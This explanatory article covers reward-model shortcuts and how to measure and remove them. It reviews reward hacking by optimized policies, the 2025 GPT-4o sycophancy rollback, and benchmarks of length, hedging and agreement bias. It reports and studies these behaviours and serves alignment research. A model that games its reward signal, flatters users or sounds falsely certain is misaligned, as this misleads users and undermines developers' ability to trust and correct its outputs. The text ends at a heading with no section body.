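# Removing shortcuts from reward models: which generalization methods work and how to test them

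## What reward-model shortcuts are and why policies find them

A reward model is trained on human or AI preferences to take a prompt and a response and return a single score. Developers use it in place of human judgment when asking a person each time would cost too much. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes using reward models to select data for fine-tuning, supply the training signal in reinforcement learning, and rank candidate answers at inference time. The policy is the language model whose outputs the reward model scores.

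Developers want the policy to increase true reward, the actual quality of its responses, which experiments approximate with correct answers, human judgment or a stronger judge. The reward model's score is only a proxy for true reward, and it tends to rise with features that are easy to add, such as length, flattery or bold type. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the preference labels in the training data but doesn't make a response good. A policy optimized for the score will usually produce more of that feature, whether or not its answers improve.

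### From preference pairs to a score

The training data consist of preference pairs: one prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The marks can come from paid annotators, from votes on a website or from another language model. The usual reward model is itself a language model with a small extra layer on top that outputs one number, r. To connect these numbers with the labels, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a labeler prefers the chosen response to σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimizes the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

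$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred is σ(1), or about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27, the loss rises to 1.31, and the gradient with respect to the gap is almost three times as large. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the loss, because it depends only on the gap.

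The loss does not depend on the reason for a label. If chosen responses are on average both more accurate and longer, a score that tracks either accuracy or length will lower the loss. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that more data of the same kind does not remove this ambiguity, because many reward functions explain the same comparisons and a spurious feature can look just like a relevant one.

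### Two ways of optimizing against the score

The first way is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and updates make high-scoring responses more likely. KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the penalty keeps the policy π near a reference policy, the model from which training started:

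$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response and β the weight of the penalty. The exact solution multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. Algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) approximate this solution.

Best-of-N samples N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, with no training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that this also reweights the reference policy, multiplying the probability of a response at quantile U of the policy's reward scores by N·U^(N−1). With N = 16, a response with the median score becomes about 1/2,000 as likely as before, and one at the top becomes 16 times as likely.

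These weights imply a simple condition for when a shortcut spreads. Shapira and colleagues prove that, under weak optimization, a feature's frequency changes by roughly 1/β times its covariance with the score across the reference policy's responses. A feature can therefore spread only if it occurs in some of those responses but not others. If the reference policy never endorses a user's false belief, for example, optimization can't amplify that behavior. Under strong optimization, extreme scores matter more relative to averages, so a few very high-scoring flattering answers can make flattery more common even when weak optimization would make it less common.

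Both procedures favor responses that are rare in the reward model's training data, which holds a few ordinary responses per prompt. Best-of-1,000 returns a response from the top thousandth, and reinforcement learning can go further because each update starts from the already altered policy. Policy-induced data are the responses an optimized policy produces, while audit data are the fixed set of responses on which developers evaluate a reward model. High accuracy on audit data is fairly weak evidence that the model scores policy-induced data correctly, particularly because optimization favors responses that the reward model overrates. Removing shortcuts is a problem of out-of-distribution generalization in that the reward model has to stay accurate on responses unlike any in its training data.

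The classic measurement of what happens otherwise comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the human. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score throughout. It rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two curves fitted the results:

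$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/2b, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The best-of-N divergence is log N − (N−1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. A curve fitted on values up to N = 1,000 accurately predicted the result at N = 60,000.

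If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall they observed mainly to the reward model failing outside its training distribution. They give length as an example. Longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher at any length, and the policy then writes answers well past the point where extra words help. A KL penalty did not fix this in their experiments. It acted like stopping the training earlier, though they warned that this result could depend on hyperparameters.

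Direct alignment methods, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, also have this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same kind of curve fits their win rates, and that smaller models extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length.

### Length, agreement and formatting

Most real shortcuts provide some evidence of quality. A longer answer, for example, may contain more information, or the same information with padding. Shortcuts based on such partly informative features, which reflect quality only some of the time, are much harder to remove, because a reward model that ignored length would also miss some of what readers value. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) address this in *One Bias After Another* by holding correctness fixed. They allow the score to depend on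 length in some cases, as long as verbosity alone does not put a wrong answer above a right one.

Sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's stance even when it conflicts with the facts, has the same structure. Agreement is fine when the user is right. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 responses that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Best-of-N made a policy more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the covariance condition predicts. They attribute the higher scores for agreement to labelers who favor it when an agreeing and a correcting response compete.

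Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *From Lists to Emojis* that both human labelers and GPT-4 favored bold text, lists and exclamation marks, GPT-4 usually more strongly. These formats don't suit every response. A list is useful in a recipe but unhelpful in a one-sentence reply. The researchers also tested how much biased data it takes to create such a preference in a reward model. They first removed all examples with the format being tested from about 71,600 preference pairs, and the resulting reward model preferred a response with a list over the same response without one 51% of the time. Adding about 500 pairs in which the list version always won (0.7% of the data) raised this to 77.5%.

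Policies readily learn formatting shortcuts because, as Zhang and colleagues argue, changing an answer's format is much easier than improving its content. A policy that already uses bold type in some answers only needs to use it in more, whereas making its answers more accurate may require knowledge it lacks.

### How a mild skew becomes a strong correlation

Length is still the best-documented case. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the longer response was chosen between 56% and 63% of the time in three open datasets. They then trained a reward model on each dataset, had a policy write eight responses to each prompt, and computed the correlation between length and score within each set of eight.

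| Dataset and source of labels | Longer response chosen | Correlation of length and score | Mean tokens, before → after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human annotators) | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack (StackExchange upvotes) | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD (synthetic pairs) | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The last column comes from comparing responses of similar length before and after PPO. On WebGPT, almost none of the reward gain remains when lengths are similar.

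WebGPT has the smallest skew but the largest correlation. Skew measures how often length predicts a label, while correlation measures how much of the variation in scores goes along with length. The correlation can therefore be high even when the bonus for length is small, if the model has learned little else. That seems to have happened with the WebGPT reward model, which picked the preferred response in only 61.5% of evaluation pairs, not far above the 55.7% from always picking the longer one. Singhal and colleagues also followed individual pairs through training and found that the gap between the two scores stayed near zero on most of them. When the model did become confident, it usually favored the longer response, including in most of the cases where it was confidently wrong. Much of the model's training signal apparently came from a small set of easy, length-biased pairs.

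Optimization then amplifies any bonus the reward model gives to a shortcut. Suppose a reward model's only input is which of two responses is longer. To match a 55.7% preference for the longer one, it needs a reward gap of only 0.23, because σ(0.23) is about 0.557. Under the KL-penalized solution with β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of the longer response by e^2.3, so two responses that were equally likely under the reference policy end up at about ten to one. Best-of-N has a comparable effect. If length and score followed a joint normal distribution with correlation 0.72, the highest-scoring of 16 samples would on average be about 1.3 standard deviations longer than a typical response.

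Singhal and colleagues tested whether the extra length was worthless by replacing the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting policies won 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons against the starting model on the three datasets. Policies trained with the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%, so those models added almost nothing beyond what a length reward achieved. The judges were language models that may themselves favor length, but such a preference cannot fully explain the wins. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave longer responses than length-only training did, yet won only 48% of comparisons.

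These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and developers have since worked hard to reduce length bias in particular, but it persists, sometimes in reverse. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including one then at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and found length-related bias in all five. Several of the newer models penalized verbosity so much that they could prefer a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. Benchmarks built to expose particular shortcuts reveal such reversals.

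### A deployed case: the GPT-4o rollback

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27, the company had concluded that this behavior was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback the next day.

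The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This signal was informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But user feedback can also favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This early assessment is at best suggestive evidence about the mechanism, because OpenAI published no experiment separating the new signal's effect from that of the other changes, such as those to memory.

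Offline evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the deployment process tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model because of the positive results. An A/B test that measures approval is unlikely to detect that a model has become too good at winning it. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to let behavioral problems block a launch.

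OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes ChatGPT's increasingly frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward signal for its optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, that signal scored outputs containing those words above outputs for the same task without them. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Although the words carry almost no information about the quality of an output, the company took several months to find the cause.

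### Families of fixes

Data rebalancing changes which preference pairs the reward model sees, or how much each one counts, so that the shortcut stops predicting the label. For example, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) weights each pair by its estimated effect on benchmark losses. Invariance training teaches the reward model to keep its score steady when only the shortcut changes, often using counterfactual pairs, which are two responses with the same content that differ in one feature. Group-robust training sorts the pairs into groups, such as those where the shorter response won, and concentrates on the group where the model does worst. Weight averaging trains several reward models and averages their parameters, in the hope that they share a sense of quality and that their individual errors cancel. Correction after training leaves the weights alone and adjusts the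 model's internal activations or its score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) applies this approach to features as simple as the number of exclamation marks. All five methods can end up moving the policy to a different shortcut.

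## Measuring which shortcuts a reward model relies on

Before repairing a reward model, a developer needs a baseline measurement of which features move its score, how strongly, and in which direction. The direction is easy to get wrong, and a length penalty will make things worse if the model already penalizes long answers. The baseline also has to cover features that nobody plans to fix, because otherwise the developer can't tell whether a fix removed a shortcut or moved the policy to another one.

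Measuring how much a reward model relies on a shortcut requires a set of responses, a feature and a statistic. Changing any of these can change the result, sometimes including its sign.

### Why a raw correlation misleads

The quickest statistic is the correlation between score and length over a few thousand responses. One problem with it is that it mixes prompts. The covariance between the score r and the length ℓ has two parts:

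$$\mathrm{Cov}(r,\ell) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r,\ell \mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid x],\, \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x]\big)$$

The first term compares responses to the same prompt x, and the second compares prompts with each other. The between-prompt term is positive if prompts that call for long answers, such as requests for essays, tend to get high scores. In theory, this term doesn't affect the optimized policy, because best-of-N chooses only among responses to one prompt and the KL-penalized solution rescales probabilities separately for each prompt. The between-prompt term is also partly arbitrary, because a reward model could add 5 to every score on essay prompts without changing the Bradley-Terry loss. Score and length would then correlate strongly across the pooled data, even if the model never gave the longer of two responses to the same prompt a higher score.

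Fein and colleagues computed both the pooled and the within-prompt correlation between score and length on the same data. They sampled 64 responses to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of open-ended instructions, and scored them with five reward models. The pooled correlation averaged 0.316 in absolute value, and the within-prompt correlation only about 0.10. For one model, AllenAI-Llama-8B, the within-prompt correlation was slightly negative (−0.06), although its pooled rank correlation on another dataset, RewardBench 2, was 0.37. When they applied an existing length correction, the pooled correlation on the AlpacaEval responses fell to 0.037, but the within-prompt correlation rose slightly, to 0.116. A developer who tracked only the pooled correlation would have concluded that the bias was gone.

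The within-prompt correlation between length and reward partly reflects real quality, so even a flawless reward model can show a positive correlation. By the covariance condition of Shapira and colleagues, it still reasonably predicts whether weak optimization will make responses longer, and it is best computed on samples from the reference policy. Testing whether the reward model rewards length itself requires changing a response's length while keeping everything else the same.

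### Counterfactual pairs and RATE

Counterfactual pairs are meant to differ in one feature and match in everything else. A script can produce them for a feature like exclamation marks. Changing length, tone or complexity requires rewriting the text, which is usually done by a language model with an instruction such as "make this longer and change nothing else". Language models don't follow the second half of that instruction very well. They also fix typos and tidy the formatting, and the reward model responds to those changes too.

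Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, proposed a way around this. They want the average treatment effect of a feature, which is the expected change in score when a response gains the feature and keeps everything else:

$$\mathrm{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y(1)) - R(x, y(0))\big]$$

Here R is the reward model's score, and y(1) and y(0) are versions of one response with and without the feature. Nobody has perfect versions of both. RATE therefore rewrites each response twice and compares the two rewrites, ignoring the original's score. If the original has the feature, the first rewrite removes it and the second puts it back:

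$$\delta = R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

Re(y, 0) means "rewrite y without the feature" and Re(y, 1) means "rewrite y with it". If the original lacks the feature, the rewriter first adds it and then removes it, and δ is again the score with the feature minus the score without it. Both texts in each comparison are rewrites, so both have clean spelling and its effect cancels. The average of δ over all responses estimates the treatment effect.

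To check this, Reber and colleagues needed a feature whose true effect they knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model, and added typos only to the reviews that start with one. One of these reviews scored −7.6. They asked GPT-4o to change only the opening, but it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite made the review start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives zero. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos. So did the naive estimate, which is the average score of reviews with the feature minus the average of those without it. The double-rewrite estimate stayed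 near zero.

For the errors to cancel, the rewriter's unintended changes must follow the same distribution in both directions, and their effect on the score must add to the feature's effect without interacting with it. Given how rewriting works, I'm inclined to doubt that the two distributions match for length.

A model asked to lengthen an answer often adds new facts, whereas a model asked to shorten one can cut padding and keep the facts, so the two rewrites may differ in information as well as length. A partial check is to resample the data so that the feature correlates more or less strongly with something else, and see whether the estimate changes. When Reber and colleagues did this with complexity and helpfulness, RATE's estimate stayed steady while the naive one changed. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost them about $60.

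Using RATE on several top reward models of the time, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length than the naive comparison did, and they suggest that length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. This seems too strong as a general conclusion, because RATE estimates an average over ordinary responses, and optimization can turn a small average bonus into a large change in the policy. They acknowledge that it isn't clear how a measured effect carries over to a policy trained on the reward. Their comparison of two related models is more useful to someone planning a fix. OffsetBias-RM was designed to correct several biases of an earlier model, FsfairX, including length. The RATE estimates suggest that the improvement on length was smaller than it looked, and that the newer model may have begun to penalize complexity.

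### RM-Bench: style against correctness

A causal effect of length on reward doesn't show that the reward model is making mistakes, since a small bonus for detail may be harmless if correct answers still score higher. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests directly for such mistakes by checking whether reward models still prefer the correct answer when style favors the incorrect one.

They started with a prompt, a correct response and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o wrote nearly all of the responses, so the reward model can't pick the correct response by recognizing a stronger model's style. For chat prompts, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers, which human annotators then checked. For math and code, they sampled repeatedly until they had one right and one wrong answer, using answer keys and unit tests to tell them apart. These original responses are detailed and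 use Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. GPT-4o stripped the Markdown to make a detailed plain-text version, then summarized that to make a concise one. In chat, the concise versions average 40 tokens and the detailed ones between 350 and 490.

With three styles for the correct response and three for the wrong one, each prompt gives nine pairings:

- Easy: the correct response has the richer style (three pairings).
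- Normal: both responses have the same style (three pairings).
- Hard: the wrong response has the richer style (three pairings).

For each split, the benchmark reports how often the correct response gets the higher score; guessing would give 50%. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence explaining that Schrödinger's cat illustrates superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics then raised the wrong sentence's score to 4.66, above the correct sentence's score.

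| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 56.2 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B | 84.6 | 72.2 | 50.2 | 34.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 |

The Skywork model had the best overall average of the nearly 40 models Liu and colleagues tested, but it scored below chance on the Hard split.

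A simplified model helps interpret the last column. Suppose the correct response gets an advantage c for its content, which varies from pair to pair, and the richer style always earns a bonus s. The reward model is right on an Easy pair if c > −s and on a Hard pair if c > s. The difference between the two accuracies is then the share of pairs with c between −s and s, where the style bonus outweighs the difference in content. A large gap can therefore mean that s is large, or that c is usually close to zero because the model barely distinguishes correct responses from incorrect ones. Normal accuracy helps separate these cases because style doesn't affect it. The Skywork model's Hard accuracy was only 28.4% in math and 30.7% in code, where its average accuracy was also low (60.6% and 54.5%). This is probably partly because it fails to detect the errors, which removing a style bonus won't fix.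 A negative gap like SOLAR's indicates that the model scores the plainer style higher.

RM-Bench also has weaknesses. GPT-4o rewrote the concise responses twice but did not rewrite the Markdown ones, and the benchmark has no step like RATE's to cancel the side effects of rewriting. The evidence that its scores predict policy behavior is also weak. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models and the policies trained with them. Higher Hard accuracy in chat was associated with policies whose benchmark results depended less on style. Across math, code and safety tasks, the correlation between reward-model accuracy and policy performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, an older and widely used benchmark.

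Developers can use general accuracy benchmarks to check that a fix hasn't damaged a reward model's overall judgment. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built one such benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, from new human prompts, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it has 1,865 cases in six subsets: factuality, focus, math, precise instruction following, safety and ties. Outside the ties subset, the model has to pick one chosen response over three rejected ones, so guessing gives 25%. A model's good score on such a benchmark is little evidence of whether it relies on shortcuts. For example, the reward model that Wang and colleagues started from scored 77.4% on RewardBench 2 and 87.6% on RM-Bench's Easy split, but 42.4% on the Hard split.

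### Five reward models under test

Fein and colleagues measured a wider range of features in five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and are built on different language models. The fourth comes from the research institute AllenAI, and the fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, verbose correct answer | Accuracy lost to hedging (points) | Agreement with user's wrong answer |
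|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 31% |

The length test uses grade-school math problems. Each model first compares a correct solution of about 170 words with a wrong one of similar length, then compares a 480-word rewrite of the correct solution with the same wrong one. DeBERTa shows the classic bias toward longer answers. It can't separate correct from wrong solutions of similar length, but it picks the correct one 84% of the time when that one is longer. The four newer models show the opposite bias, and their accuracy drops by 7.5 to 25 points when the correct solution is verbose. Some of that drop may come from other changes in the rewrite, which a fairly small model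 produced in a single pass.

Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data curated to remove the preference for long answers. Wang and colleagues cite the Skywork-Reward-V2 models as state of the art in robustness to length and formatting on RM-Bench, so a model can look robust on one test and overcorrected on another. The direction of the length bias can also vary with the task. Skywork-Llama-8B penalized verbose math solutions, but the within-prompt correlation between its scores and length was positive (0.13) on AlpacaEval responses. It therefore makes sense to measure the bias on the kinds of prompts the policy will train on.

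The hedging test adds "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of an answer. A reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last. But accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average when the correct answer was the hedged one. On multiple-choice math, the four newer models preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer less than 6% of the time. They also preferred the direct version almost every time on math questions they got wrong themselves, so the penalty for hedging has little to do with how much the reward model knows. Training a policy on these scores would reward it for sounding certain even when its answer is wrong.

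The sycophancy test adds a suggested answer to the user's message. Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest when there was no suggestion, so uncertainty about the answer cannot explain agreement with a wrong suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the models still agreed with it in 24% to 63% of cases on average. Rates also varied considerably by dataset. Skywork-Llama-8B agreed with 12% of wrong suggestions on one question-answering dataset and 51% on multiple-choice math. Interpreting these rates requires comparing them with the rates for correct suggestions. AllenAI-Llama-8B agreed with 99.6% of correct suggestions and 58% of wrong ones, so it does distinguish between them but is strongly biased toward agreement. DeBERTa agreed with 60% of correct suggestions and 63% of wrong ones, which suggests that correctness hardly affected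 its agreement.

All five models were also sensitive to the position of the correct answer in a list of options. On multiple-choice math, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions A to D was 28 points for DeBERTa, which favored the last option, and between 8 and 17 points for the others. On MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, the standard deviation was at most about 5 points for the newer models. Multiple-choice questions are rare in reward model training, so this problem is probably less urgent than length or agreement.

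The last feature is the style of particular language models. For ten such models, Fein and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to a response, per byte of text, relative to the median of the other nine. They then correlated this measure with the reward over 4,800 responses. The average absolute correlations were only 0.08 to 0.12, but all five reward models tended to score text higher when it was typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (correlations of 0.18 to 0.37). This is their weakest evidence of a shortcut, because the correlations pool responses to 2,400 prompts and do not hold quality fixed, so text typical of that model may simply be better on average.

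Fein and colleagues reduced the length, hedging and position biases by removing a direction from the reward model's activations, but this did not work well for the agreement and model-style biases.

### Searching for shortcuts nobody has listed

Every test so far starts with a feature that someone thought of, and no one would have thought to test for OpenAI's goblins. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose features. The model is given a prompt, two responses and which one the reward model scored higher, and it writes short descriptions of features that may explain the higher score. A second language model tests each description by adding the feature to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The description passes if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The first model is then trained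 to favor descriptions that pass over those that don't.

After this training, between 38% and 48% of its descriptions passed in both directions, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without any training. The test is fairly easy to pass because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If the edits only added random noise to the scores, about a quarter of the descriptions would pass in both directions.

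Passing also doesn't make a behavior a shortcut. In one example, a response to the question "Why can cattle fly?" gained 2.7 points when the editor put a plain statement that they can't at the front, which is a real improvement. To find likely shortcuts in one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues took 50 response pairs and kept descriptions that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human label. Another language model merged and filtered what remained into six behaviors:

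- padding an answer with repetition
- using more formal or technical wording
- restating the user's own context
- broadening the scope beyond the question
- sounding more decisive
- adding precise-looking uncertainty estimates

A coarser list with a single measure of "confidence" might miss the last two. One makes an answer sound surer and the other adds caveats, so they could cancel out.

Such a search can miss shortcuts for three reasons. First, He and colleagues discard the pairs on which the reward model and the human labelers agree, which hides any shortcut that leads both to the same choice. Labelers share several of the best-known shortcuts, including the preference for lists and bold type. Second, the sample has only 50 pairs, so a behavior that appears in 1% of pairs has about a 60% chance of being absent from it, even before any pairs are discarded. Third, the search can only find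 behaviors that a language model can describe and edit in or out.

Ravuru and Srivastava's *UNMASK* (2026) makes candidate shortcuts easier to check at scale, though mainly for text classifiers. A language model writes each proposed feature as a small piece of code that returns true or false for any text. They run the code over the whole dataset, test whether the feature predicts a label, and repeat the test on held-out data. Because a model may ignore a pattern in its training data, they then edit the feature out of individual examples to see whether the classifier's prediction changes. Of ten features that predicted labels in a dataset of sentence pairs, one classifier relied on nine and another on six. On film reviews, the classifier relied on none of the features they found. They also found spurious patterns in RewardBench 2's preference data, but they ran only the statistical stages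 there, so they did not test whether any reward model uses those patterns.

Both searches work on responses that already exist, so they can't find shortcuts that appear only in policy-induced data.

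## How removing one shortcut can strengthen another

A fix to a reward model matters through the policy it leads to, so judging a fix means comparing two policies. One optimizes the original score and the other optimizes the corrected score, starting from the same reference policy and with the same KL penalty. Lamparth and colleagues classify fixes by two differences between these policies: the change in true reward, and the shift in off-target shortcuts, which are all the shortcuts other than the one the developer set out to remove. Let π be the original policy, π′ the policy after the fix, R the true reward, and φ_j the amount of shortcut j in a response. The two quantities are then:

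$$\Delta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R], \qquad \Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j]$$

### Five possible outcomes

| True reward | No off-target shortcut shifts | An off-target shortcut shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Removed | Removed with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Moved |
| Falls | Overcorrected | Moved, with harm |

Suppose a developer corrects a reward model's preference for length, and the policy's answers become shorter. If the answers also become more accurate and the policy's use of other shortcuts doesn't change, the fix removed the shortcut. If they become more flattering but no more accurate, the policy has replaced length with flattery, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. If accuracy falls while flattery, confidence and formatting stay the same, the fix overcorrected. Lamparth and colleagues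 prove that scores on audit data alone can't distinguish these outcomes.

These definitions don't take into account how much the target shortcut changes. A fix for length counts as "removed" if true reward rises and the off-target shortcuts don't change, even if the policy's answers are as long as before, so developers should report the target's shift as well. The definitions also count an off-target shift in either direction as a side effect. If the shorter answers are more accurate and also less flattering, the outcome is "removed with a side effect", even though few developers would object to less flattery.

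The definitions also ignore shifts in features that affect true reward, which excludes most partly informative features. For example, if lists sometimes help readers, a policy that switches from writing longer answers to using more lists would not count as having moved. Lamparth and colleagues accept this because it leads them to miss some cases of moving rather than report false ones.

In practice, no average stays exactly the same, so researchers have to decide how large a shift must be to count. They also have to choose which shortcuts to track. If they don't measure the shortcut that the policy moved to, a harmful fix will look overcorrected.

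Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too large or because it removes something readers value. To tell which, Lamparth and colleagues suggest multiplying the correction by several values between 0 and 1. If any of the scaled-down corrections gives higher true reward than no correction, the full correction was too large. If none does, scaling it down won't help. The outcome can also depend on the data used to fit the correction, because human and AI labelers have different biases.

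### The additive rule

Computer vision researchers encountered this problem earlier. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li and colleagues studied image classifiers with two shortcuts, the background and an object that often appears beside the main one. They found that reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on the other. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the wider field, warns of the same effect and adds that the usual evaluations only confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts.

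Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, derives a rule for when this happens. Each example has a core signal, which is the evidence that ought to decide the label, and several shortcuts that either agree with the correct label or oppose it. The strength s of each is the log-odds that it agrees with the label in the training data, log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is how often it agrees. For a linear classifier trained by logistic regression, the margin in favor of the correct label is:

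$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{agreeing}} s_j - \sum_{\text{opposing}} s_j$$

The classifier is right when M is positive. The terms add because the shortcuts are independent of one another given the label, and log-odds from independent evidence add. If a developer randomizes one shortcut in every training example, that shortcut no longer carries information about the label. Its weight falls to zero, so it drops out of both sums, and the other weights don't change.

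This is easy to apply to preference pairs, because Bradley-Terry training is logistic regression on the difference between two responses. M is then the better response's score minus the worse one's. Suppose the strengths are 2.0 for the core signal, 1.5 for length, 1.8 for confidence and 1.0 for formatting. Length would then agree with the label in 82% of training pairs, confidence in 86% and formatting in 73%. The table shows the margin before and after the developer neutralizes length.

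| Confidence and formatting | Before, length favors the better response | Before, length opposes it | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both favor the better response | 6.3 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Only confidence favors it | 4.3 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Only formatting favors it | 2.7 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| Both oppose it | 0.7 | −2.3 | −0.8 |

In one example pair, the better answer is long, hedged and plainly formatted, and the worse one is short, confident and full of bold type. The original reward model scores the better answer 0.7 higher (2.0 + 1.5 − 1.8 − 1.0). Removing the length shortcut changes the margin to −0.8, so the worse answer wins. The preferences for confidence and bold type are as strong as before, but the preference for length no longer partly offsets them.

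The worst case over all groups nevertheless improves, from −2.3 to −0.8. This always happens in Alavi's model, because neutralizing a shortcut removes a term that can count against the correct label. The worst case is still negative here, and it becomes positive only if the core signal outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined. That would require neutralizing at least two of the three shortcuts, and any two would be enough.

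Overall accuracy can hide these changes. The reward model gets two of the eight groups wrong before the fix and two after it, so a benchmark with equal numbers from each group would show no change. On pairs distributed like the training data, the model would look slightly worse. Among pairs where the core signal points the right way, errors rise from 2.6% to 3.8%, because length agrees with the label more often than it disagrees.

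### How well the rule holds up

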